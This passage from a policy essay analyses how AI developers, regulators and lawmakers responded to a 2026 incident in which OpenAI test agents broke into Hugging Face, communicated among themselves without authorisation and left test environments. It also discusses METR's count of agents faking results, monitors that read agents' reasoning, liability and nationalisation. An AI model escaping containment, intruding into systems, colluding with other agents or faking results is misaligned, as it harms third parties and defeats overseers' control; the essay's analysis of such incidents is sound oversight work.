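The two companies also promised to let independent experts work inside them as embedded evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this commitment in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could watch a dangerous test as it happens, whereas an investigator who arrives a month later has to rely on the records. The evaluators' usefulness depends on terms the company sets, such as whether they may publish criticism and whether the company may end the arrangement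 at a day's notice.

### METR's investigation

OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and the research group Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face break-in. According to METR (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and took no payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of what agents had done, including their unedited reasoning. METR praised this access as a precedent for later investigations.

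METR's investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's systems, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. METR could explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but its remit did not allow it to investigate why OpenAI had not acted on what its staff saw in May.

What happened in May matters more than the scorer for deciding whether to trust OpenAI. The company admitted in its own report that it should have responded sooner. But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a later New York Times report that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the break-ins. An investigator free to choose the subject would probably have interviewed those executives.

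The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. For the worst incidents, METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation, run the models involved and analyse the training data. Access to training data matters because OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during a training run that helped produce the model, and records from one week in July can't show how that happened.

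### The White House accord

On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Mascellino, the accord sets out four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should then make its own assessment, and a committee of independent directors should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

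On 3 December, the companies and the administration set deadlines, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for keeping its models out of systems they should not enter. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have the board committees meet by then to review compliance.

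A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet examined anything. The auditor will then judge the company's controls against standards the company probably wrote, and report to the company's directors. Responsible Care also added outside auditors, but researchers could find no effect. The accord's drafters could improve on that programme by adding a measurable target, such as a maximum share of test runs in which an agent tries to leave its environment.

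Breaking the accord carries no legal penalty. Trump called it morally binding and praised the companies for policing themselves, while Amodei called it only "a start". There may be an indirect penalty, because the Federal Trade Commission acts against deceptive business practices and might bring a case against a company that falsely advertises that an independent auditor has approved its controls. Outsiders can check whether a company hired an auditor by a promised date, but a company can keep a promise to "aim" for a meeting even if the meeting never happens.

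The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was already investigating the industry. Infobae reports that the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each on 14 October, and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. By early November it had accused neither company of breaking the law. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the White House task force that oversees the accord. The companies may take the task force more seriously because one of its leaders can subpoena them. But his two jobs may also conflict, somewhat as the Atomic Energy Commission's did, because he investigates companies that the administration wants to succeed.

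The FTC's inquiry also covers METR. That may produce useful evidence, but if a law enforcement agency can obtain anything METR sees, developers have a reason to show METR less next time.

### Limited harm, repeated failures

The known harm was modest compared with the chemical and nuclear accidents. The agents stole data, misused other people's computers and wasted police time, but there are no reports of injuries. If an institution's legitimacy depends on its results, these losses alone would not justify taking AI development away from companies whose products many people find useful.

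The repetition is more worrying, though most of the incidents that came to light after July had happened before the companies made their changes. The German website incident therefore cannot show whether OpenAI's August measures worked, but the incident of 20 September can, because it happened after them. In OpenAI's favour, it stopped the affected run and disclosed the incident within days, whereas the Hugging Face attack had gone on for most of a week before its staff noticed.

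OpenAI has reported that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company deployed the monitor it tested after the break-in, when its engineers already knew what to look for, so the monitor might do worse against something new.

OpenAI also found that agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. If, for example, the rate fell from one run in ten to one in a thousand, a test with 1,200 agents would still produce about one agent that compromised the infrastructure, on average. In July, a single agent's discovery quickly spread to hundreds of others, so a large reduction in the risk from each agent may not be enough when many agents can communicate.

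These findings suggest that the break-in was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense, because OpenAI already had safeguards that would probably have prevented or shortened it but had not applied them to its internal tests. But agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all went beyond their test environments within a few months, so the problem isn't limited to one badly run company. Transferring OpenAI's models to one of those rivals would give them to another company that had a similar failure. The evidence supports common testing requirements, such as stronger isolation and continuous monitoring, more than it supports replacing a single developer.

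### Promises, pauses and late disclosures

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in one day after discovering it. This is some evidence of honesty, but a company that cared only about money would also have disclosed its role, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement, and investigators would probably have identified the company anyway. OpenAI said nothing for weeks about the German website, which outsiders were less likely to connect with it, and that silence is also consistent with self-interest.

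Other disclosures don't fit this pattern. OpenAI disclosed in its August report that staff had seen warning signs in May, which few outsiders could have learned otherwise, and on 16 September it published a framework for disclosing incidents. According to 24 Chasa's *Аризона разследва OpenAI заради опасения от атаки на техни ботове срещу банки*, OpenAI promised to put transparency first even when an incident's importance was still uncertain. The best evidence about OpenAI's integrity will be whether reporters keep finding serious incidents that it knew about and had not announced.

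Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic removed that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The usual argument for such a change is that a careful developer that stops alone lets less careful ones move ahead.

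Anthropic changed the rule openly before it applied, which is more honest than breaking it in secret and doesn't by itself breach Buchanan and Keohane's criterion of integrity. In August, Anthropic also paused some risky training that the new policy may not have required it to pause. Its conduct was therefore better than the removal of the pledge might have suggested.

The episode still shows that a voluntary pledge gives the public little protection. Anthropic had made the pledge to itself, so it could drop it, and it did so when competition made the pledge harder to keep. A competitor's lead will probably matter most to a company's directors when models are improving fastest. If the argument about less careful rivals is correct, it supports a rule that binds all developers, so that none loses its position by stopping.

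### Whether directors can remove a chief executive

The accord relies on independent directors to see that problems are fixed. OpenAI's experience in November 2023 suggests that directors may find this difficult. The board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

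The board had full legal power to dismiss its chief executive, and no investor could outvote it, but it could not run the company without its staff. The dismissal may have failed because nobody could have removed a popular chief executive whose employees had valuable shares to lose. It may also have failed because this board acted badly, giving almost no reasons and having no convincing successor ready. If the directors had published evidence of a danger, more of the staff might have supported them. We can't tell from a single case how much each factor contributed.

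In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. Nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the corporation's board at the time, so using the removal power would mostly have meant removing themselves. The foundation's safety committee, however, can stop the release of a model. The attorneys general of Delaware and California secured these terms before agreeing to the change, so the company can't simply withdraw them.

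The power to stop a release is probably more useful than the power to dismiss a chief executive. A committee can delay one model without causing a crisis, and employees are unlikely to resign over a few weeks' delay. But a committee that learns of problems only from managers may not know when to use its power. The July break-in and the 20 September incident also both happened before release, while models were still in testing or training.

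Nvidia provided a second example in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned during a national security scandal as the board reportedly prepared to remove him. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump had lobbied the directors. The government asks these companies for independent board oversight, yet it had pressured a board over its most important decision, the choice of chief executive. Nvidia makes chips and its agents had not attacked anyone, but it signed the same accord.

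The companies still control most of the reforms. OpenAI can end its pauses, and it admitted METR by choice. Any signatory can stop following the accord. The terms that state officials secured in 2025 are an exception, because they give elected officials a way to object if OpenAI abandons those terms. But they give nothing to Hugging Face, to the owner of the German website, or to people in other countries.

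### Self-correction and liability

The Trump administration prefers to leave the response with the companies. In Stan (2026), *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent agrees that people at these companies must accept responsibility. When an interviewer mentioned executives asking for regulation, he answered, "Well, then they should slow down."

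His reply is somewhat persuasive, because a company that calls its own work dangerous does not need permission to do less of it. The pauses show that companies can stop, at least briefly. But he ignores the reason Anthropic's critics and defenders both give for its changed pledge, which is that a company falls behind its competitors if it stops alone. Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, reports that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI cited their pauses while asking for tighter rules. A sceptic might add that large developers can afford regulation more easily than small ones can, so their support for it is not purely public-spirited.

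Others think existing law can deal with the problem if courts hold the companies liable for what their agents do. Ferguson argues that records of the incidents show systems following their instructions, not acting on their own. Common Dreams quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who similarly objects that words such as "rogue" make faulty design look like independence. If an agent is a badly built tool, its maker should pay for the damage as any other manufacturer would. OpenAI should pay even if the agents did go beyond their instructions, because it chose to run them with weaker safeguards.

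State governments have begun to test this approach. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in the autumn, claiming it had developed a dangerous product without adequate safeguards or supervision. Arizona opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over agents' apparent intrusions into banks. The investigation may end without charges.

Liability doesn't require lawmakers to know in advance which safeguards work, but it is weakest for the largest risks. Suppose a developer runs a test with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion. If the developer can pay only $100 billion, its own expected loss is $100 million, so it has a reason to spend only a tenth as much on prevention as the risk warrants. Compulsory insurance would reduce this gap, but no insurer could easily cover the full $1 trillion. Victims also need evidence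 about what happened inside the developer, which holds most of that evidence itself.

The EU's AI Act already allows fines of up to 3% of a company's annual sales. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* reports, citing Bloomberg's sources, that the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October and may open formal investigations in December or January. The Act has exemptions for research, but the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks. It should reserve the largest fines for concealment, to avoid discouraging honest reports.

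### Compulsory rules

OpenAI asked Congress in September for mandatory testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reports. By early December Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for requiring developers of the most advanced models to follow a safety framework. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but Trump can veto a bill, and he opposes rules he thinks would slow the industry.

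The main proposal in the House of Representatives could also remove protections. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers to disclose risks, undergo audits or report incidents. But Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, published a summary in November stating that more protective state laws would remain in force. The difference matters to states such as California, which has just created its own system for recognising AI evaluators.

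In Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, the technology industry's representative, Matt Schruers, argues that a company operating nationwide needs one consistent standard. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replies that states acted because Congress did not, and that a three-year ban on state rules is too long in a field that changes so fast. Both could accept a strong federal law. But if Congress passed a weak law that displaced the states' rules, the companies would have less outside oversight than they have now.

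Compulsory rules would satisfy the demand for public control better than the accord does, provided officials can find out whether companies comply, which may get harder. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, says oversight becomes more difficult as models grow more powerful. OpenAI relies on monitoring that reads an agent's written reasoning, and this would be much less useful if future models reasoned in a form people could not follow.

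### A federal accident investigator

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, want Congress to create a federal body that investigates serious AI incidents. It would be modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and can demand documents and testimony. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports their objection that everyone known to have examined the Hugging Face break-in did so with OpenAI's consent. The new body could compel evidence, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, investigations would open only after defined triggers, cover only the incident and keep certain information confidential.

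An investigator of this kind would have been free to ask OpenAI about May, whereas METR could only have complained or refused to take part. The Chemical Safety Board had similar independence when it rejected Bayer's claim to secrecy.

The transportation board cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. It finds the cause of an accident and makes recommendations, and American law keeps its conclusions about cause out of lawsuits for damages. Witnesses have less to fear from it than from an agency that can punish them, so a similar investigator for AI would also ease the problem that the FTC's inquiry creates for METR. But the board's recommendations work in aviation largely because the Federal Aviation Administration can turn them into orders. AI has no such agency, so a developer could ignore the investigator's recommendations, though publicity and any lawsuits that the findings prompted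 would put some pressure on it.

AI incidents can also be easier to miss or hide than plane crashes. An agent may enter a company's system without anyone there noticing, and the developer may be the only one who could find out. An investigator that waits for obvious accidents would miss many incidents, so Congress would have to require developers to report incidents and keep the records. The White House task force has ordered companies to report safety incidents immediately, but OpenAI and Anthropic had delayed such notices in some cases, according to Infobae. A legal duty to report, with a penalty for concealment and leniency for prompt reports, would give an investigator much more information.

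## Transferring control of AI development to public bodies

A federal accident investigator would leave AI developers in charge of their models. Other proposals would transfer some or all of the developers' decisions to a public body. These proposals differ in what they would transfer, though people often call them all nationalisation.

| Proposal | What would move | What the company would keep |
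|---|---|---|
| Licensing | The final decision on training or releasing a model | Ownership, staff and all other decisions |
| Part-ownership | Votes and a share of the profits | Daily management |
| Nationalisation | The whole firm | Nothing |
| Allied project | The most advanced training work | Smaller models and products |
| Ban | Nothing, because the activity would end | Work below the banned level |

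### Licences for training and release

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants governments to license advanced models much as they license aircraft. He argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that legislation moves too slowly for a technology that could change completely in the years Congress takes to act. Under his proposal, government agencies or accredited private bodies would test every model above a threshold of computing power, and the government could block or delay an unsafe one (Goel, *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants AI regulated like aviation and pharma*). According to InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026), the government could also reverse a release, but only because of four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three.

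A licence to release a model would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during testing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that governments intervene earlier. Developers would first have to notify the government of a very large training run, later submit a written case that it was safe, and eventually obtain approval before starting. A developer that refused could not buy enough advanced chips. Belfield acknowledges that the plan depends on advanced AI continuing to need enormous computing power. If someone found a way to train a dangerous model with much less, inspectors watching the large data centres could miss it.

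### Half the shares

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. His office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, describes a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. According to Broadband Breakfast, the tax would apply to companies in the AI business with annual gross receipts of at least $200 million. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business, and the public would receive shares only in the AI business.

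An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares. The president would nominate its seven members from a bipartisan list that Congress supplied, and the Senate would confirm them. Half the votes could block a shareholder resolution but not pass one. Shareholders also rarely vote on model releases, so the commission would need influence over the directors. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), a hostile account, reports that Sanders also wants the government to have board seats.

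The senator's office values the fund at $7 trillion and suggests an annual payment of 5%, or just over $1,000 for each American. The Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* puts half the equity of the top seven companies at about $2.5 trillion, which at the same rate would pay about $370 each. Either payment would give the public a financial interest in the companies it was supposed to restrain. On the senator's figures, if delaying a dangerous model cut the companies' value by a tenth, each American's annual payment would fall by about $100.

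In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders similarly object that companies may give up stock because they expect the government to protect its investment with favourable policies. Schneier and Sanders would rather tax the companies' energy use and have the government develop its own AI.

Support for public stakes crosses party lines. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* reports that Vice President JD Vance has said Trump favours giving Americans a stake in AI companies. Trump's administration had already taken about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. But Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). The Washington Examiner argues that the plan's tax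 is a confiscation, for which the Constitution requires just compensation. Courts would probably have to decide whether Congress can use its power to tax in this way.

### Taking the whole firm

The journalist Spencer Ackerman called for full nationalisation on 30 October 2026 in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026). He argues that a few untrustworthy owners control a weapon of mass destruction. He also argues that outsiders can't tell whether the developers are building something lethal or exaggerating its power to raise their share prices, and he thinks both are possible.

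Ackerman's main example is a draft bill that Anthropic supports. He says the bill would let regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion of damage. He calls this permission to harm up to 50 people, which is unfair because a threshold for blocking a model doesn't excuse its developer from liability for smaller harms. But the example supports his complaint about control, since a company is proposing how much danger the public must face before officials may block a model.

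Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, argued that the owners should get nothing, in reply to readers who thought Ackerman wanted to bail them out, and suggested using the Defense Production Act. That law lets the president require companies to put government orders first, a much weaker power than confiscation. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, so nationalisation would probably need a new law. Compensation at market prices could exceed $1 trillion for each of the largest developers.

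The government could avoid paying most of the compensation by waiting for the companies to fail financially. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose that the government take over the two companies if investors abandon them. Their research would move into national laboratories under Congress, while local or regional public bodies would run the data centres like water utilities. However, a takeover would depend on a company's finances rather than the danger it posed, so a profitable developer that repeatedly lost control of its agents would stay in private hands.

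### An allied project

Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies build the most advanced models together with companies, in secure facilities. They would agree on a pilot project, run it, increase their investment if it worked, and then bring in the remaining private projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last. Belfield expects such a partnership to be more legitimate, safer and harder to misuse than a project run by one state or by large technology companies.

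Amodei has expressed interest in something similar, though he did not offer to hand over his company. When CBS asked him in a September interview whether he would hand control of Anthropic's AI to the government, he answered, "To the right combination of governments," according to The Blaze (2026). When pressed, he said he didn't know about "handing over" but favoured "some kind of joint governance" among democracies, which would take years to arrange. Under joint governance, Anthropic could keep its owners and staff and still make most of its own decisions, so his remark is much clearer support for international oversight than for nationalisation.

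### A ban on superintelligence

On 3 September 2026 Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Their summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets out these terms:

- Nobody may develop or deploy artificial superintelligence.
- Advanced AI development must pause until a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules and a process for reviewing models.
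- The regulator, a cabinet-level agency with an expert advisory board, will monitor advanced models, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.
- A company that violates or evades the ban or the pause faces the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolving the company. A person faces up to 20 years in prison.
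- The United States will seek agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

The bill would therefore combine a permanent ban with a temporary pause, and would probably lead to some form of licensing for whatever remained legal. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* called the legislation "forthcoming", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that day that the sponsors had not released the full text. Ten days later, Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should resist imposing a moratorium, as an interviewer recounts in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed when its session ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so the wealth fund bill would also have to be reintroduced.

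The bill's definition of superintelligence is a serious problem because a court might well find that existing products already meet it. The definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The sponsors' other test is whether a system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. That test is closer to the danger they describe, but regulators would find it harder to measure.

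### Whether private control is illegitimate

The case for nationalisation depends on four claims: that private control of AI is illegitimate, that the state is a legitimate successor, that the state would do no worse than private developers, and that it could take over safely.

Some AI company leaders come close to conceding that private control is hard to justify. Amodei told CBS that it had "always been very strange" for a private company to build this technology. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, Altman said in March that it might be better for AGI to be a government project, though he didn't think this likely. On a democratic-control account, they have good reason to be uneasy because the public never authorised the companies.

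But the democratic objection applies only to some decisions. The public has a strong claim to decide whether a developer may run a thousand agents with weakened safeguards, and a much weaker one to set the price of a coding assistant. If a licensing agency controlled the dangerous decisions, the objection would give little reason to take over the rest of the company.

Senator Sanders makes a separate argument for public ownership in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. He says that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so its wealth must benefit humanity. *Reason* replies that influence does not create ownership, since every inventor uses earlier inventions. Sanders could answer that AI companies copied particular books and articles, often without permission, but that would support paying their authors rather than the public. His argument also conflicts with his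 own bill, because if humanity supplied the knowledge, it is hard to see why only Americans should receive the dividend.

### Whether the state is a legitimate successor

An elected government has a mandate that no AI company has, and regulating dangerous technology is part of its job. But the right to regulate AI doesn't automatically include the right to own and use the most capable models. A government already has police, courts and an army, and with those models it could watch its citizens far more closely than a company could.

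A dispute in February 2026 made this danger more concrete. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. According to jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to change the company's terms. It then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. This restricted military contractors from doing business with the company, according to CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. If the government had owned Anthropic, it could have ordered the change, and an employee who objected could have done little except resign.

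Elected officials have a better claim than Anthropic to decide which weapons the army uses, because voters can remove the president but not the company's chief executive. But the dispute shows that limits on surveillance should be in a law that binds the government whoever owns the models. Without such a law, nationalisation would remove one of the few obstacles to misuse.

Amodei worries that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. Suppose each of five private developers has an independent 5% chance over ten years of falling under the control of someone who would use its models to seize power. The chance that this happens to at least one is about 23%. If it did, the others could help to detect or resist the abuse. A single state laboratory with a 10% chance would be less likely to fall under such control, but nobody else would have comparable models with which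 to resist the state. A nationalised industry would therefore need unusually strong checks from courts, Congress and inspectors who did not report to the laboratory's managers.

The seven-member commission in the wealth fund bill is one such check, but its independence would depend on the president not removing its members, and Trump has removed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Opinion polls give limited guidance. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), the presenter Margaret Brennan reported on 11 October that 50% of respondents to the network's own poll said AI would "create more problems than it solves", 29% said it would solve more, and 21% didn't know. She added that 45% wanted the government "to restrict use and development of AI". Her wording may not match the questionnaire. It doesn't mention ownership, so the answers fit support for licensing or a ban at least as well as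 support for nationalisation. Even a large majority for nationalisation would be evidence only that people saw it as legitimate.

### Whether a public laboratory would perform no worse

Adam Thierer makes the fullest case against government control in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He opposes both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies, and "soft" versions such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that in a market, companies try different ideas and customers reject the bad ones, whereas under government ownership officials would decide which companies to support and which technical solutions to develop. He also thinks state control of communications technology has historically threatened free speech. He prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulations.

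Thierer's argument about discovery is persuasive for ordinary products. Customers can compare two coding assistants in an afternoon, and a government monopoly would have less reason to improve its own. Reason magazine adds that politicians who wanted to control Facebook once thought its dominance was permanent, but teenagers later lost interest in it.

The argument is much weaker for safety, because customers don't bear all the risk. Hugging Face could not have protected itself by choosing another supplier, because it had never bought the agents that attacked it. Competition can also reduce safety. Anthropic, for example, dropped its pledge to pause, partly because rivals might overtake it. A single public laboratory would have no domestic rivals, although it might still race against foreign ones.

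Supporters of nationalisation usually give too little weight to the concern about speech. Many people now get information from chatbots, and a government that owned the main ones could influence how they described its opponents. Democratic oversight might make public AI open and free of advertising, as Schneier and Nathan Sanders expect, but a president facing an election would also have reasons to want favourable answers from it.

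They also point to the American national laboratories' work on spaceflight and nuclear power, and to public AI laboratories in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore. These examples show that governments can do excellent research, but not that governments could keep pace with the leading companies or that public ownership makes a laboratory safer. A government that owned the laboratory would be both promoter and regulator, as the Atomic Energy Commission was, so it would need a separate agency with the power to stop the government's projects.

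The claim that a state laboratory would perform at least as well as a private one is unproven. It is more plausible for containing dangerous experiments than for developing useful products, which is a reason to transfer only the first task.

### Whether the handover can be made safely

AI laboratories depend heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that staff have never written down. A government could seize a laboratory's computers and trained models in a day but could not force its researchers to stay. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, told CBS that America has only about 2,000 AI researchers, so even a few hundred departures could matter. In 2023 most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow their dismissed chief executive to Microsoft.

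Schneier and Nathan Sanders would set pay at civil service levels and let anyone dissatisfied leave. Their plan assumes that the companies have already failed, in which case the researchers might have few better offers. If the government seized a profitable company, rivals would immediately hire its best people. Taking over every American developer at the same time would prevent domestic rivals from doing so, but researchers could still move abroad.

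The government would need some of the company's employees even if it never trained another model, because somebody has to know which systems are running, what they can reach and how to shut them down. The months after a seizure would also be a tempting time to steal a model. Belfield reported in 2024 that no company had security good enough to stop a criminal gang or a dishonest employee, and a takeover would make many employees resentful.

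A voluntary transfer would be less dangerous. fasterplease's *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders* describes a plan by the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner under which developers and cloud companies would agree to join a government-led consortium. The companies would keep more of their staff, but they could also bargain for weak controls. Belfield's pilot would let governments learn to run a secure laboratory before anyone depended on it.

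In the earlier worked comparison, a successor with a dangerous first three years needed 21 years to make up for them. Newer AI models replace older ones within months, so a long-run safety advantage may come too late if the next few years are the dangerous period.

### Rival states and people without a vote

Governments might also race one another. In September the Democratic representative Ro Khanna said he had written to DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies, asking them to slow down, as American developers were proposing to do. None had replied, according to CBS News' *Full transcript of "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan," Sept. 20, 2026* (2026). If only the United States banned advanced AI, Chinese developers could continue, so the ban bill calls for international agreements and export controls. Any strict licence would face the same problem, though it could be adjusted more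 easily than a ban if other countries refused to cooperate.

Nationalisation could make the AI race worse. China's government may see an American company as a commercial competitor, but it would have more reason to treat a state laboratory as a weapons programme. Belfield expects an allied partnership to be less adversarial than a national project. That seems right for relations among the allies, but less certain for relations with a country that the partnership denies advanced chips.

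The allied project would give people in member countries an indirect say through their governments. People in Brazil or Nigeria would have no say, although an escaped agent could reach their computers just as easily. American nationalisation would exclude even the allies. Belfield also wants an international AI agency that would monitor safety and share the benefits of AI with countries that accept its rules. Sharing the benefits would give more countries a reason to join, but the agency would have to both promote and police AI, a combination that worked badly in nuclear regulation.

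### Which transfers can be undone

Licensing is the easiest transfer of control to reverse. Congress could raise the threshold or repeal the law, and an agency could return decisions to companies in stages, as the Federal Aviation Administration did with Boeing. The government could sell its shares in AI companies, but selling trillions of dollars' worth would take years, and voters might not want to give up the annual payment.

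A later government could privatise a nationalised laboratory, but it could not easily recreate five competing companies once they had been merged and had lost many of their staff. An allied project becomes similarly hard to reverse once it absorbs the remaining private projects, so governments should test the pilot thoroughly before then.

Lawmakers can end a pause whenever they choose. Destroying a model is more serious, but a developer that kept its methods and data could train another at considerable cost. Publishing a model is much harder to undo. If a public laboratory made its most capable models freely available in the name of openness, a later government could stop further releases but could not recall the copies already in circulation.

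### Reserve powers without a change of owner

American bank regulators already have the power to take over failing banks. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, they took control on a Friday, reopened it the following Monday and sold most of it within three weeks.

A similar law for AI could let an agency stop a developer's training runs, take custody of a dangerous model or appoint someone to run the developer's safety work. Congress could name the triggers, such as hiding a serious incident or letting AI agents escape twice through the same fault. A court could review the decision within days, and the takeover could expire after 90 days unless the agency showed that the danger remained. An AI laboratory is harder to take over than a set of bank accounts, so the agency would need trained staff and up-to-date technical records from each developer.

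On its own, the reserve power would only partly meet the democratic objection. If a company is free to decide until something goes wrong, the people at risk have no control over the decision that causes the first disaster. A licence would have to cover dangerous training and testing from the start, and the reserve power would apply if the developer broke its terms. With both in place, the public would control the decisions that endanger it, while the company stayed privately owned and kept its ordinary business. The government could still tax the owners' wealth if people objected to it. People abroad would still need treaties or rights of their own to challenge the agency's decisions.

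Officials could also abuse a reserve power. The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to remove a developer's restrictions, not to make its models safer. A new law should therefore let the government use a model it has taken into custody only to contain the danger, and not for purposes such as surveillance or weapons.
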